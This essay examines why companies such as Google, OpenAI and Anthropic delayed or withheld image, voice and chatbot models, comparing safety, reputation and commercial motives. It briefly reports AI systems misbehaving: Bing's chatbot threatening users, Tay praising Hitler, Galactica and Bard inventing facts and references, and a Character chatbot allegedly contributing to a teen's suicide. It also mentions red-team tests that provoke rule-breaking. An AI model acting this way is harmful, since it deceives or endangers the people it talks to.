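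OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in spring 2022, then added up to 1,000 people a week. On 20 July it began inviting a million people from its waiting list (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). Users got some free credits and could buy 115 more for $15, or about 13 cents a request. OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 28 September, when DALL-E 2 had more than 1.5 million users. It said it could do so because it had new ways to detect misuse and better filters against sexual and violent images (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022).

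Google announced Imagen in May and Parti in June, and released neither. Poor quality does not explain the decision, since both models scored better than DALL-E 2 on a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) reports 7.23 for Parti, 7.27 for Imagen and 10.39 for DALL-E 2, where lower is better. The Parti researchers warned against relying on this measure alone, but people in Google's tests also preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's.

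The Imagen paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), gives unusually specific reasons for withholding the model. Google feared that people would use it for harassment and misinformation. It had trained Imagen partly on a public collection of web images in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Its own small tests suggested that Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. The Parti team often used animals instead of people in its examples and published a long list of the model's failures, such as its tendency to draw bananas when asked for a plate without any.

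A company looking for attention would have had little reason to advertise these faults. Google also published its methods in enough detail that Stability AI, a start-up, listed Imagen among the work its own model had drawn on. The evidence fits caution better than hype or a wish to keep the technology from rivals. But Google also had a brand to protect, and a biased or pornographic image would have damaged that brand even if it harmed no one else.

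Stability AI's model, Stable Diffusion, ran on an ordinary gaming computer, and the company intended from the start to publish it. In *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI reported that more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. The weights leaked onto 4chan, an anonymous message board, 12 days after the hosted release. The leak is weak evidence about the security of hosted access, because researchers could already download the model and pass it on. Solaiman considers such selective downloads unreliable for that reason.

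People on 4chan used the leaked model to make pornographic images of celebrities, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates to 17 August. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate" and pointed to the software's filter, but users could switch it off (Mind Matters, 2022). The company officially released the whole model on 22 August, so the leak had brought the danger forward by only a few days. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) identified the decision to publish the model as the crucial difference from DALL-E. People later used Stable Diffusion to create images of child sexual abuse, according to Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*.

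These harms are stronger evidence for caution than anything OpenAI found when it looked for misuse of GPT-2. They also show the limits of one company's restraint, because OpenAI's filters could stop its customers from making a pornographic image, but by late August those customers could download a program without a working filter.

A month before Stable Diffusion came out, OpenAI had already started inviting a million people to use DALL-E. Competition may have hurried the end of the waiting list, which came five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. In November, OpenAI let other companies build DALL-E into their products, and by then it had more than 3 million users, according to *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

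Google moved more slowly. It first let a few people try Imagen through a testing app with its own waiting list, as Digital Camera World's *Google's AI text-to-image generator is ready for public testing* reported. In December 2023 it offered a second version, Imagen 2, to specially approved business customers, and PetaPixel's *Google’s Latest AI Image Generator Does Text and Logos Too* (2023) called the company "cagey". Soon afterwards, in *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, Google announced that people in most countries could make images with it in its chatbot, Bard. Google had thus given up its general refusal within two years, although it still ran the model on its own servers and none of these products carried Parti's name.

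### Voices

Developers have been slower to release programs that copy a person's voice. In January 2023 Microsoft presented VALL-E, which could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording, and withheld it because people might use it for impersonation. Meta gave a similar reason that June for withholding Voicebox. In March 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which needed 15 seconds of speech, and offered it only to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's consent.

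OpenAI was already using Voice Engine for the ready-made voices in ChatGPT, so it was selling the model's speech while withholding the ability to copy a voice of the user's choice. Shevlane had this kind of distinction in mind, and OpenAI could make it only because it ran the model itself.

All three restrictions lasted longer than those on the image models. Microsoft announced a successor, VALL-E 2, in 2024 and said it had no plans to put it in a product or give the public access. By early 2025, Meta still hadn't published Voicebox's weights, nor had OpenAI opened Voice Engine's copying feature to everyone. Meanwhile, the start-up ElevenLabs had been selling voice copying since January 2023, and within days of the launch people had used it to make celebrities appear to say offensive things.

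The larger companies held back even after ElevenLabs released its product, so they had not been waiting only for a rival to move first. This supports the view that they withheld their models out of caution, but a large company also has more to lose from a lawsuit or a scandal than a start-up does. From late 2023, however, Microsoft did offer approved customers a separate voice-copying service that required the speaker's recorded consent.

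### Two delays at OpenAI

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It said it had used the months between to make the model safer, and had brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers such as help with weapons. The delay is evidence of caution, but much of this work also improved the product, since businesses don't want a model that insults their customers or invents facts.

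Some members of the public also used GPT-4 before the testing period officially ended. In February, OpenAI's partner Microsoft had opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to people on a waiting list, and in March it confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. By then the chatbot had threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist.

OpenAI published almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety in its technical report. Fortune (2023) reported that critics, including Musk, were again asking what was open about OpenAI. In this case, nobody had to guess at a commercial motive, because the company had stated it.

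The second delay was to a language model whose weights anyone could download, OpenAI's first since GPT-2. Altman promised it in March 2025. In June he postponed it, saying that the researchers had done something unexpected and needed more time. On 11 July he postponed it again for safety tests, explaining that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. The Chinese company Moonshot released a powerful downloadable model, Kimi K2, the same day, and some observers suspected that OpenAI was worried about looking weak beside it.

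OpenAI published two models on 5 August, 25 days after the second postponement, and described a test that matched the reason Altman had given. Its researchers had retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Such a test makes sense only for a developer about to lose control of its weights, so it is good evidence that the safety concern was real. But OpenAI's engineers may also have spent those 25 days improving the models, and Altman's explanation in June suggests that quality had already been a concern.

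## Why did Google keep its chatbots from the public before ChatGPT?

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Google published papers about the chatbot and played recorded conversations with it at a conference, but let very few people outside the company use it. Google's managers have attributed the delay to concerns about safety and the company's reputation, and to the chatbot's faults. Some former employees add that the chatbot threatened Google's search business.

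### Meena

Google introduced Meena in January 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) describes it as a program with 2.6 billion parameters that could chat about any subject. Google trained it for 30 days on 40 billion words from public social media conversations, leaving out messages that another program had flagged as unsafe or offensive. For each reply, Meena generated 20 candidates and chose the one it calculated to be most probable.

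The researchers paid online workers to chat with Meena and judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They needed the second question because a dull program can make sense most of the time. One that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" passed the first test 70% of the time. The overall score, called the sensibleness and specificity average, is

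SSA = (% of replies that make sense + % that are specific) / 2

People talking to each other scored 86% on SSA, Meena scored 79%, and the best of the other chatbots scored 56%. But SSA measures how human a conversation seems, so a chatbot can score well while being rude or dangerous. It is also a weak test of accuracy, because the workers judged replies by common sense and the chats were too short to go far into any subject.

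Google published transcripts of Meena's conversations but did not release the model. In its announcement, Google said it was not offering even a research demo because of the difficulty of dealing with safety and bias. It said it might share the model later, but never did. Google gave its safety explanation long before ChatGPT came out, so it did not invent it to excuse coming second.

### LaMDA

The team then built a much larger chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented it in May 2021 by playing two recorded conversations, in which it spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. The *Wall Street Journal* describes the event in a March 2023 report, which also appeared on Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Two Google vice presidents wrote at the time that minimising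 the risks was "our highest priority", although presenting a program that nobody could test looks like hype.

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes the LaMDA model, which had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and was trained on 1.56 trillion words. The researchers kept Meena's two tests of quality and added a third, whether a reply was interesting. They also scored safety and what they call groundedness.

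For the safety score, workers held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. They chatted naturally, raised sensitive subjects, or tried to provoke it into breaking its rules. Other workers checked the replies against a list of objectives that followed Google's published AI principles, such as avoiding unfair bias. A reply passed if at least two of three workers found no violation of any given objective. The researchers then trained LaMDA to predict such ratings for its own drafts. It threw out drafts with a poor predicted safety rating, and from the rest it sent the one with the highest value of

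3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is LaMDA's estimate of the chance that people would give the draft that rating.

Groundedness measures how often a reliable source supports the replies that make factual claims. To raise it, the researchers trained LaMDA to look things up. When one of them asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's first draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Miró, whose career began decades before her first solo exhibition. After a search, LaMDA dropped the claim and mentioned her Japanese flower arranging. Even with searches, sources supported only 73.2% of the replies that made factual claims, though the rest were not necessarily false.

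Thoppilan and colleagues found that a larger model was not much safer. Training on the workers' ratings helped considerably, but LaMDA still did much worse than people on both safety and groundedness. Most testers found common faults but missed rare ones, a serious gap for a company whose products reach billions of people. They call LaMDA a recipe for eventually making "production-ready versions". Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, the two researchers who pressed Google hardest to release the chatbot, co-wrote the paper. They may not have agreed with every line, but clearly some of LaMDA's developers, and not only Google's managers, thought it was unfinished.

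### What happened inside Google

De Freitas started the chatbot as a side project. Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer design used in most modern language models, joined him later. The *Journal*'s account of their attempts to release it relies partly on unnamed sources.

| What the *Journal* reports | Who said it |
|---|---|
| De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, to put it in Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demo | Unnamed people |
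| Google refused even a limited release of Meena because it fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness | Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project |
| Google barred wider releases after many reviews | A Google spokesman, who gave only "various reasons" |
| Executives feared for the company's reputation and its search advertising | Unnamed current and former employees, and others |
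| Pichai asked the two researchers to stay, without promising a release | Unnamed people |
| The two thought they would have "more luck launching stuff as a startup" | Shazeer, in a recorded interview |

Google's spokesman confirmed the refusals. Concern about safety and fairness is the best-supported explanation, because Nemade gave it under his own name and had little reason to flatter the managers who had blocked his project. But he could report only what the managers told the team, and a manager who was worried about advertising could also have cited the AI principles.

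*The Batch*, an AI newsletter, suggested in *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War* that the executives also held back because Google's firing of two prominent AI ethics researchers had made them sensitive to criticism. One of the researchers, Timnit Gebru, had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models (Google denies that it fired her). The criticism may well have made managers more cautious about LaMDA, but it probably doesn't explain the first refusal. Gebru left in late 2020, and Nemade, who worked on the chatbot only until that year, was most likely describing an earlier decision.

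De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which opened its chatbots to the public in 2022. Users could talk to imitations of famous people or to characters they had invented.

### Blake Lemoine and the AI Test Kitchen

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA for offensive language, published conversations with it and claimed that it was sentient. Google replied that his concerns had no merit and fired him for breaking its rules on confidential information. LaMDA had learned from text in which people describe their feelings, so its talk of having feelings was poor evidence that it had any. But the episode illustrated a danger that Thoppilan and colleagues had warned of in January, that people treat humanlike programs as persons even when they know they are talking to a program.

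Lemoine told the *Journal* that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, but decided against it when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. He is the only named source for this, and he had a reason to exaggerate his own importance. Google did announce a limited release at that conference through AI Test Kitchen, an app it opened in August to small groups of Americans who had signed up. They could use LaMDA to imagine a place, break a goal into steps, or talk about dogs. If they tried to change the subject from dogs, LaMDA steered the conversation back.

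Some members of the public could use Google's chatbot through an app three months before ChatGPT appeared. The app was a strict form of the structured access that Shevlane recommends. Its limits protected users from harm and Google from embarrassing screenshots. They also hid most of what made LaMDA impressive, which helps explain why few people remember the app.

### How Google explained itself after ChatGPT

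At a staff meeting in early December 2022, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. According to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) reposted, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would hurt it more, because people have to trust its answers. Dean said Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving "more conservatively". He also thought the technology wasn't ready, and joked that such a chatbot might say elephants lay the largest eggs.

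Google's emphasis was different in public. Robison (2022), in *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*, reports that James Manyika, a senior vice president, spoke at a conference that same month of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges". The two accounts are compatible, since a chatbot that harms people also harms its maker's reputation. But when Google's staff asked why a start-up had got ahead, Dean compared what the two companies had to lose. A start-up's chatbot can hurt its users just as badly, so concern for users would not by itself explain why Google was slower.

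Later that month, Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red". Citing a memo and an audio recording, they wrote that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT, and that Google had moved staff, including some from its Trust and Safety department, to develop and release new AI products. Pichai later said he had not used the phrase himself, but Fortune (2023) noted that he did not deny there had been a code red. Google also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help (Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*).

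Google announced Bard, a public chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. Google told the *Journal* that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement. Google opened a public waiting list on 21 March. In a television interview in April, Pichai acknowledged that Bard made things up, which he called "expected" because nobody had solved the problem. Google's early remedy was a button for checking Bard's answers with an ordinary search (Murray, 2023).

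Later accounts have been franker, though the speakers knew how the story had turned out:

- Pichai said in autumn 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line" anyway. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that it wasn't yet at a level where "people would've been okay with Google putting out that product".
- Brin gave a harsher verdict at Stanford that December, in a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025). Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google "messed up" by investing too little, and was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things".
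- Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google on LaMDA before leading AI at Microsoft, recalled in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics". He said they predicted that it would never be safe, would always invent facts, and would undermine the search business.

Pichai's claim that Bard was only months away is hard to test. Google opened Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT, but it reorganised much of its staff to do so.

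### What a bad launch cost

In March 2016, Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter, where users goaded it into supporting Adolf Hitler, and Microsoft took it down within a day. The *Journal* reports that some Google employees had this failed launch in mind while their colleagues were working on Meena.

Meta had a similar failure two weeks before ChatGPT came out, when it opened a demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers and offered to help scientists. Users found that it wrote convincing nonsense and invented references, and Meta closed the demo after three days. Galactica came too late to influence Google's refusals in 2020 and 2021, but it was a recent example when Dean spoke of reputational risk.

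Like Galactica, ChatGPT invented references, but the public loved it. Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for science, while Sam Altman called ChatGPT a "preview of progress" and told people not to rely on it for anything important. People seem to forgive a chatbot's mistakes more easily when they haven't been led to expect accurate answers. Google could hardly lower expectations that far, because its main business is answering questions.

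Bard soon showed that Google had reason to fear a bad launch. In an advertisement for its launch, Bard credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day, though investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft's progress. Neither Tay nor Galactica had done comparable damage to its maker.

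### Users, brand, advertising or quality?

There is good evidence that Google held back its chatbots out of concern for users, including its 2020 statement about Meena and the detailed account of LaMDA's faults in early 2022. But that concern doesn't easily explain why Google refused to let outside researchers use the chatbot. Giving a few experts access would have carried little risk, and they might have found faults that Google's paid workers missed, just as OpenAI's partners did useful work on GPT-2. Google later launched Bard even though it still made things up, but this is weaker evidence against concern for users than it seems, because Bard added less harm once millions of people could get the same from ChatGPT.

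Character's history gives some support to those who thought the technology could hurt people. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character and Google, alleging that a Character chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. Thoppilan and colleagues had acknowledged that their safety ratings did not capture slow harms, such as a user coming to depend on a chatbot. None of this shows what Google's managers were thinking in 2020, but it makes their caution look more reasonable than it did in the months after ChatGPT's success.

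Fear of losing search advertising probably added to Google's resistance, but the evidence suggests it was not the main reason. The motive would have been powerful, since advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who runs a rival start-up, told Grant and Metz that people who get a perfect answer won't click on any ads. However, the memo and recording behind their report concern Google's response to ChatGPT, not its earlier refusals. The evidence about those refusals comes from the *Journal*'s unnamed sources and from Suleyman, who now works for a competitor and lists search as one objection among several. Google also withheld its image generators Imagen and Parti in 2022, although neither could replace a search engine.

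Google had good reason to doubt the quality of its chatbots. LaMDA made unsupported claims, and Google had feedback from outsiders who tried an experimental writing tool. One of them, the novelist Robin Sloan, found it impressive at first but disappointing "in a thousand little ways", as he put it in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023). But Bard still had the same basic fault when Google released it, so the company's standard must have changed more than the technology had. Pichai's remark in 2025 suggests why. He spoke of what people would accept from Google, which means the chatbot had to be good enough for the company's reputation.

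Google's fear of damaging its brand explains more than any other reason. It explains the refusal to give researchers access, the app that would talk only about dogs, and what Dean told the staff. It also fits the timing of Bard, because after ChatGPT came out, Google risked looking outdated if it released nothing. Commey's inequality counts damage to a brand as lost profit, so we can't tell from Google's restraint how much its managers cared about users, though some of the people who reviewed the chatbot may have cared a great deal.

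### Why people remember a missed opportunity

The *Journal*'s report was fairly balanced, noting that Google's approach could prove prudent because Microsoft had just had to restrict its Bing chatbot after it gave strange and inaccurate answers. Other outlets mainly repeated the part about Google's missed chance. Digital Trends' *Google missed big chance with ChatGPT-like tech, report claims* described a "golden opportunity" lost to an "overly cautious attitude".

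The story that Google's delay was a mistake was persuasive because ChatGPT's success was easy to see. ChatGPT reached a million users within days, while nobody could point to a person whom an earlier Google chatbot would have misled or hurt. Google's own behaviour supported the story too. It rushed out a rival in February 2023, which suggested that it no longer believed in waiting, and a co-founder later said the company had been too scared. In August 2024 Google hired Shazeer and De Freitas back in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, which people compared with the cost of letting them launch their chatbot earlier.

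Few people accused Google of hype for withholding LaMDA, a charge OpenAI had faced over GPT-2. Google had said less about the danger of its chatbot and more about the work still to do, and people could use ChatGPT before they could try LaMDA freely and be disappointed by it. Once ChatGPT was popular, critics no longer doubted that LaMDA was worth having and instead asked why Google had not released it.

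How much Google lost by waiting is less clear than it seemed in 2023. Fortune reported in December 2025 that Altman had declared a code red of his own after Google released Gemini 3, telling staff that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". Two months later Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that Google had entered a "golden era", and credited Brin and Page's return to the work. Google gave up the first two years of a new market to OpenAI but had the money, computers and researchers to catch up, whereas a smaller developer that held back a chatbot in 2022 could not count on recovering.

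## Why did Anthropic hold back Claude in 2022, and how good is the evidence for its account?

Anthropic, like Google, had a working chatbot before ChatGPT appeared, but it had no search business to protect and little reputation to lose. Dario and Daniela Amodei had founded the company in 2021 with other former leaders of OpenAI. In the summer of 2022 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, decided not to release the chatbot, Claude. He has since said he did not want to set off an arms race in AI. This explanation has some independent support, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and the details most flattering to the company were the last to emerge.

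### When Claude was ready

Anthropic first gave its account in *Core views on AI safety*, an essay published on 8 March 2023. The company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had put safety research ahead of a public release. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 *Time* profile, places Amodei's decision to hold the model back in the summer of 2022, when the company had just finished training it. Benjamin Mann, another co-founder, reportedly dates the first chatbot to March 2022, and employees reportedly used an internal version through Slack, a workplace messaging program.

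All these dates could be right. Developers usually train a chatbot in stages, first on large amounts of text and then on examples of good conversation, so a rough chatbot in March could have become an impressive one by the summer. But it is unclear from the dates when Anthropic first had something it could have released, so it is also unclear how long it waited.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to The Star's *New ChatGPT challenger emerges with 'Claude'* (2023), companies including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had been testing Claude for a few months when Anthropic offered it to businesses. Willison (2026) dates that launch to 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. ForkLog reported that Anthropic was still admitting only a limited number of people from a waiting list. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 in the United States and Britain, with a new website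 for the general public.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, from 2025, Amodei put the delay at "roughly six months". That would mean it began in mid-September 2022, about two and a half months before ChatGPT's release, and lasted until Claude's launch in March, three and a half months after it. Amodei's wish not to start a race can explain only the delay before ChatGPT, because by December OpenAI had started one. Anthropic must have had other reasons for the rest, such as testing Claude or turning it into a product.

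### How the story grew

In February 2026, Amodei gave a fuller account, which differed from earlier ones, on a podcast with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). He said Anthropic had worried that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, so it waited until another company had released first. He thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months and had probably meant giving up Anthropic's lead in consumer AI.

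| Account | Why Anthropic waited | What waiting cost it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Safety research came first, and Claude was then further ahead of public models | None given |
| Perrigo, 2024 | Amodei worried about the consequences of releasing it | A chance of fame and fortune |
| Council on Foreign Relations, 2025 | Anthropic was unsure how safe Claude was, and unsure it wanted to start a race | "Real commercial consequences" |
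| The Singju Post, 2026 | A release would start an arms race | Probably the lead in consumer AI |

Anthropic was already warning in its 2023 essay that rapid progress might set companies or nations racing to deploy AI that nobody could trust. Just before mentioning Claude, it wrote that it generally didn't publish its work on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be careful even about demonstrating such abilities. A reader could easily infer that it had kept Claude private for the same reason. But the essay describes the decision as putting research before a product. Anthropic presented it as a sacrifice only later, once it was clear how popular chatbots had become.

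Anthropic also had something to gain each time it gave this account. It published the essay six days before it launched Claude, so customers learned that the new product had once been well ahead of anything the public could use. At the Council on Foreign Relations, its president, Michael Froman, told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing", and Amodei cited the delay as one counterexample. Kamath told Amodei that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good, and suggested he be more open about seeking a profit. Amodei disagreed, told the story of Claude, and asked people to judge Anthropic by its actions.

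By then, a reputation for restraint was very valuable to the company. Fortune (2026) reported that month that Anthropic had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic also loosened an earlier pledge to pause development that month. Amodei told Kamath that warning people about AI is not an effective marketing strategy, and that Anthropic's support for regulation holds it back commercially. He may be right about both, but neither point applies to the story of holding back Claude, because a company loses nothing by mentioning an old sacrifice.

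NDTV reported that Amodei had "revealed" the decision on the podcast, although Anthropic had published it almost three years earlier. Amodei called it "well documented". Most of the many reports of it can be traced to Amodei or Anthropic, so their number adds little to the evidence.

### What people heard in 2022

Statements from before ChatGPT's release are more useful, because nobody yet knew what would happen. In 2022, Anthropic published research on training a chat assistant to be helpful and harmless, and finding ways to make one misbehave. These papers support its claim that it was using its chatbot for safety research, but they don't show whether it had seriously considered releasing one.

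In an interview apparently from March 2022, one of Anthropic's founders said that the company should not race ahead or "ramp up excitement or hype about giant models", but should build what it needed for safety research, using models reasonably close to the best available. This fits the later explanation well, though the founder was describing a general attitude, not a decision about Claude.

The most useful witness is Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI from outside Anthropic, who recalls discussing the company's plans with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out. He understood that Anthropic would build models at least as good as anyone's and study them in private. It would release only second-best models, and only after someone else had gone first. Branwen wrote this down more than a year later, so he could have misremembered some of it. But other people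 were accusing Anthropic of breaking its word at the time, so he is unlikely to have invented something in its favour.

Anthropic therefore probably already preferred not to go first when ChatGPT appeared. The evidence about why it held Claude back that summer is weaker, because a company can have a sincere policy of restraint and still delay a particular product for other reasons.

### Money, FTX and an unfinished product

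Anthropic was small, with roughly 50 employees by Perrigo's count, and a popular chatbot needs a lot of expensive computing. But in April 2022 the company had announced $580 million in new investment, about $500 million of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It also could have offered Claude to a few companies and a waiting list, as it did the following March, rather than to millions of people at once. A shortage of money or computers would therefore explain a small release better than no release.

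Anthropic raised more money around the time it launched Claude. ForkLog reports that Google invested $300 million in February 2023 and that Spark Capital invested another $300 million in March, at a valuation of $4.1 billion. This timing could mean that Anthropic released Claude as soon as it could afford to. It also fits Amodei's account that OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT changed the situation for everyone, since ChatGPT had by then made investors keen on chatbots.

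The collapse of FTX cannot explain the original decision. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, several months after Amodei had decided to wait and less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Losing a rich backer may have made Anthropic more careful with money that winter, but it also gave the company a reason to start earning revenue, which would have made it release Claude sooner.

The lack of a product is a better explanation. In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), a transcript of a podcast interview, Mann recalls that he started the product team from scratch and had to convince the whole company that it needed a product "instead of just being a research company". He does not say when this was. If it was still true in the summer of 2022, Anthropic had few people who could have turned Claude into a product, and many who saw no need to. Keeping Claude private would then have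 been closer to carrying on as usual than to giving something up. This fits the 2023 essay, in which research came first, better than it fits the *Time* profile, in which Amodei turns down fame and fortune. Both could be accurate, since a chief executive may see an opportunity that his staff do not want to take.

It is also hard to tell an unfinished product from an unsafe one. Mann gives the later example of a program that lets Claude operate a person's computer. Anthropic built a prototype for consumers but could not make it safe enough for people to trust, so it released a version only to software developers, through its API. He cites this as evidence that Anthropic doesn't chase headlines, but a company would also hold back such a program if it worked badly. Amodei's remark that Anthropic wasn't sure of Claude's "safety properties" in 2022 is ambiguous in the same way, and work on such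 problems may well account for much of the delay after ChatGPT.

### Did Claude hurry ChatGPT?

If Anthropic kept Claude private to avoid a race, it matters whether OpenAI knew about Claude anyway. After Anthropic published its account in 2023, a contributor to an online forum on AI safety claimed, without giving a source, that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. The contributor's best guess was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but they put the chance of this at only about 30%.

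Press reports support a weaker version. The *New York Times* reported in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had worried that rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and had hoped that an early launch would bring feedback they could use to improve GPT-4. In November 2023, the *Atlantic*'s *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* reported that rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders then told employees to launch one within weeks. A later *Atlantic* article, as summarised in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, gives the same two motives of beating competitors and seeing how people would use the program.

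These reports rely largely on unnamed people, but they agree that OpenAI was in a hurry and that competition was one reason. The reports do not establish that anyone at OpenAI had used Claude, or that OpenAI would have waited much longer without it. OpenAI already had the model behind ChatGPT, and it knew from Google's papers that at least one other company had a capable chatbot. Amodei told Kamath that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models" in 2022, so by his account Anthropic was not the only company that could have started the race.

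If rumours about Claude did hurry OpenAI, then Anthropic helped to start the race by building a powerful chatbot, even though it didn't release it. Withholding Claude could still have gained time, because a public launch in the summer would have alerted everyone, whereas a rumour reached only a few people. Another contributor to the forum discussion argued similarly that a secret model speeds up rivals less than one they hear about, and that a public demonstration or a product speeds them up most. By this reasoning, withholding Claude could plausibly have gained Amodei's "few months" compared with releasing it in 2022, but may have gained no time compared with never building it.

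Waiting to release Claude may well have lost Anthropic the lead in a huge consumer market, but Amodei is unlikely to have foreseen a loss that large in the summer of 2022. Even the people releasing ChatGPT badly underestimated it. In a passage from the *Atlantic* that Willison reproduces, OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't even notice the launch.

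### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

Claude 1 and Claude 2 were weaker than GPT-4, so for a year Anthropic's releases fitted the policy that Branwen described. On 4 March 2024 it released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version, Opus, beat its rivals on most of the usual tests. Anthropic had pushed the frontier, the field's term for improving on the most capable models available. Mann later said that with Opus, Anthropic was "finally at the frontier". Several people who followed AI safety objected that the company had told them it would not push the frontier.

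Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed after talking to Amodei that not advancing the frontier was company policy. Branwen then disclosed that he had formed the same impression in October 2022. A later critic reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive and another early investor, had also understood it that way, and that Anthropic's leaders had told prospective employees the same thing. Some of these people had money or a career at stake, so a misunderstanding would have mattered.

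Anthropic employees gave a different account. Some told one of the critics that the company had never made an explicit commitment, although staying behind the frontier might have been its practical priority a couple of years earlier. Another employee, who had been part of the AI safety community since before Anthropic existed, wrote that he had hardly heard of the supposed promise until Claude 3 came out. He agreed that colleagues used to talk about timing releases carefully, but said he had always understood this as strategy, not a commitment. When the critics answered that a different employee had called the idea widespread in 2022, he replied that they had misdescribed his colleague's statement.

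The 2023 essay partly supports both sides. Anthropic wrote that it must "make every effort" to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, and said it had begun deploying Claude because its lead over public models had shrunk. A reader could reasonably expect Anthropic to keep waiting for others. But in the essay Anthropic also warned against "excessive caution" that would leave safety researchers with models far behind the best, and made no promise about which models it would release. The essay mentions plans for public commitments, but these concerned safety standards for developing models above a certain level of ability, not staying behind competitors.

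Anthropic's policy was still unclear in March 2023. A reader of the essay had heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to be near the front but not at the very front, and pointed out that it was releasing Claude while it seemed to be ahead of anything public. Even a smaller lead would have put Anthropic at the very front. GPT-4 came out on the same day as Claude and took the lead, so nobody found out what Anthropic would have done if Claude had still been the best model available.

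Several people with no obvious reason to coordinate remembered much the same thing, so Amodei likely described something close to a policy of going second. Their memories are much weaker evidence that he promised to keep to it. One critic's list of possible explanations included that listeners heard more than Amodei meant, that he changed his mind, and that he deliberately deceived them. The critic argued that even an honest misunderstanding would be serious, because Amodei was raising large sums to build a technology he considered dangerous. This complaint is fair whichever explanation is right, because Anthropic benefited when investors and recruits believed it would hold back, and when it released Claude 3 it could have said publicly that its approach had changed.

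Amodei might answer by pointing to what he called the "one-time overhang" of 2022, a gap between what developers could already do and what the public had seen. On this view, Anthropic could delay the race by holding Claude back only while nobody else had shown the public a good chatbot, and ChatGPT permanently ended that situation. Releasing Claude 3 would then break no rule, because the reason for waiting had gone. But Branwen and Moskovitz had understood Anthropic's policy to be a standing one, and Amodei used this phrase on the podcast two years after the dispute began.

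### Why safety-minded readers split

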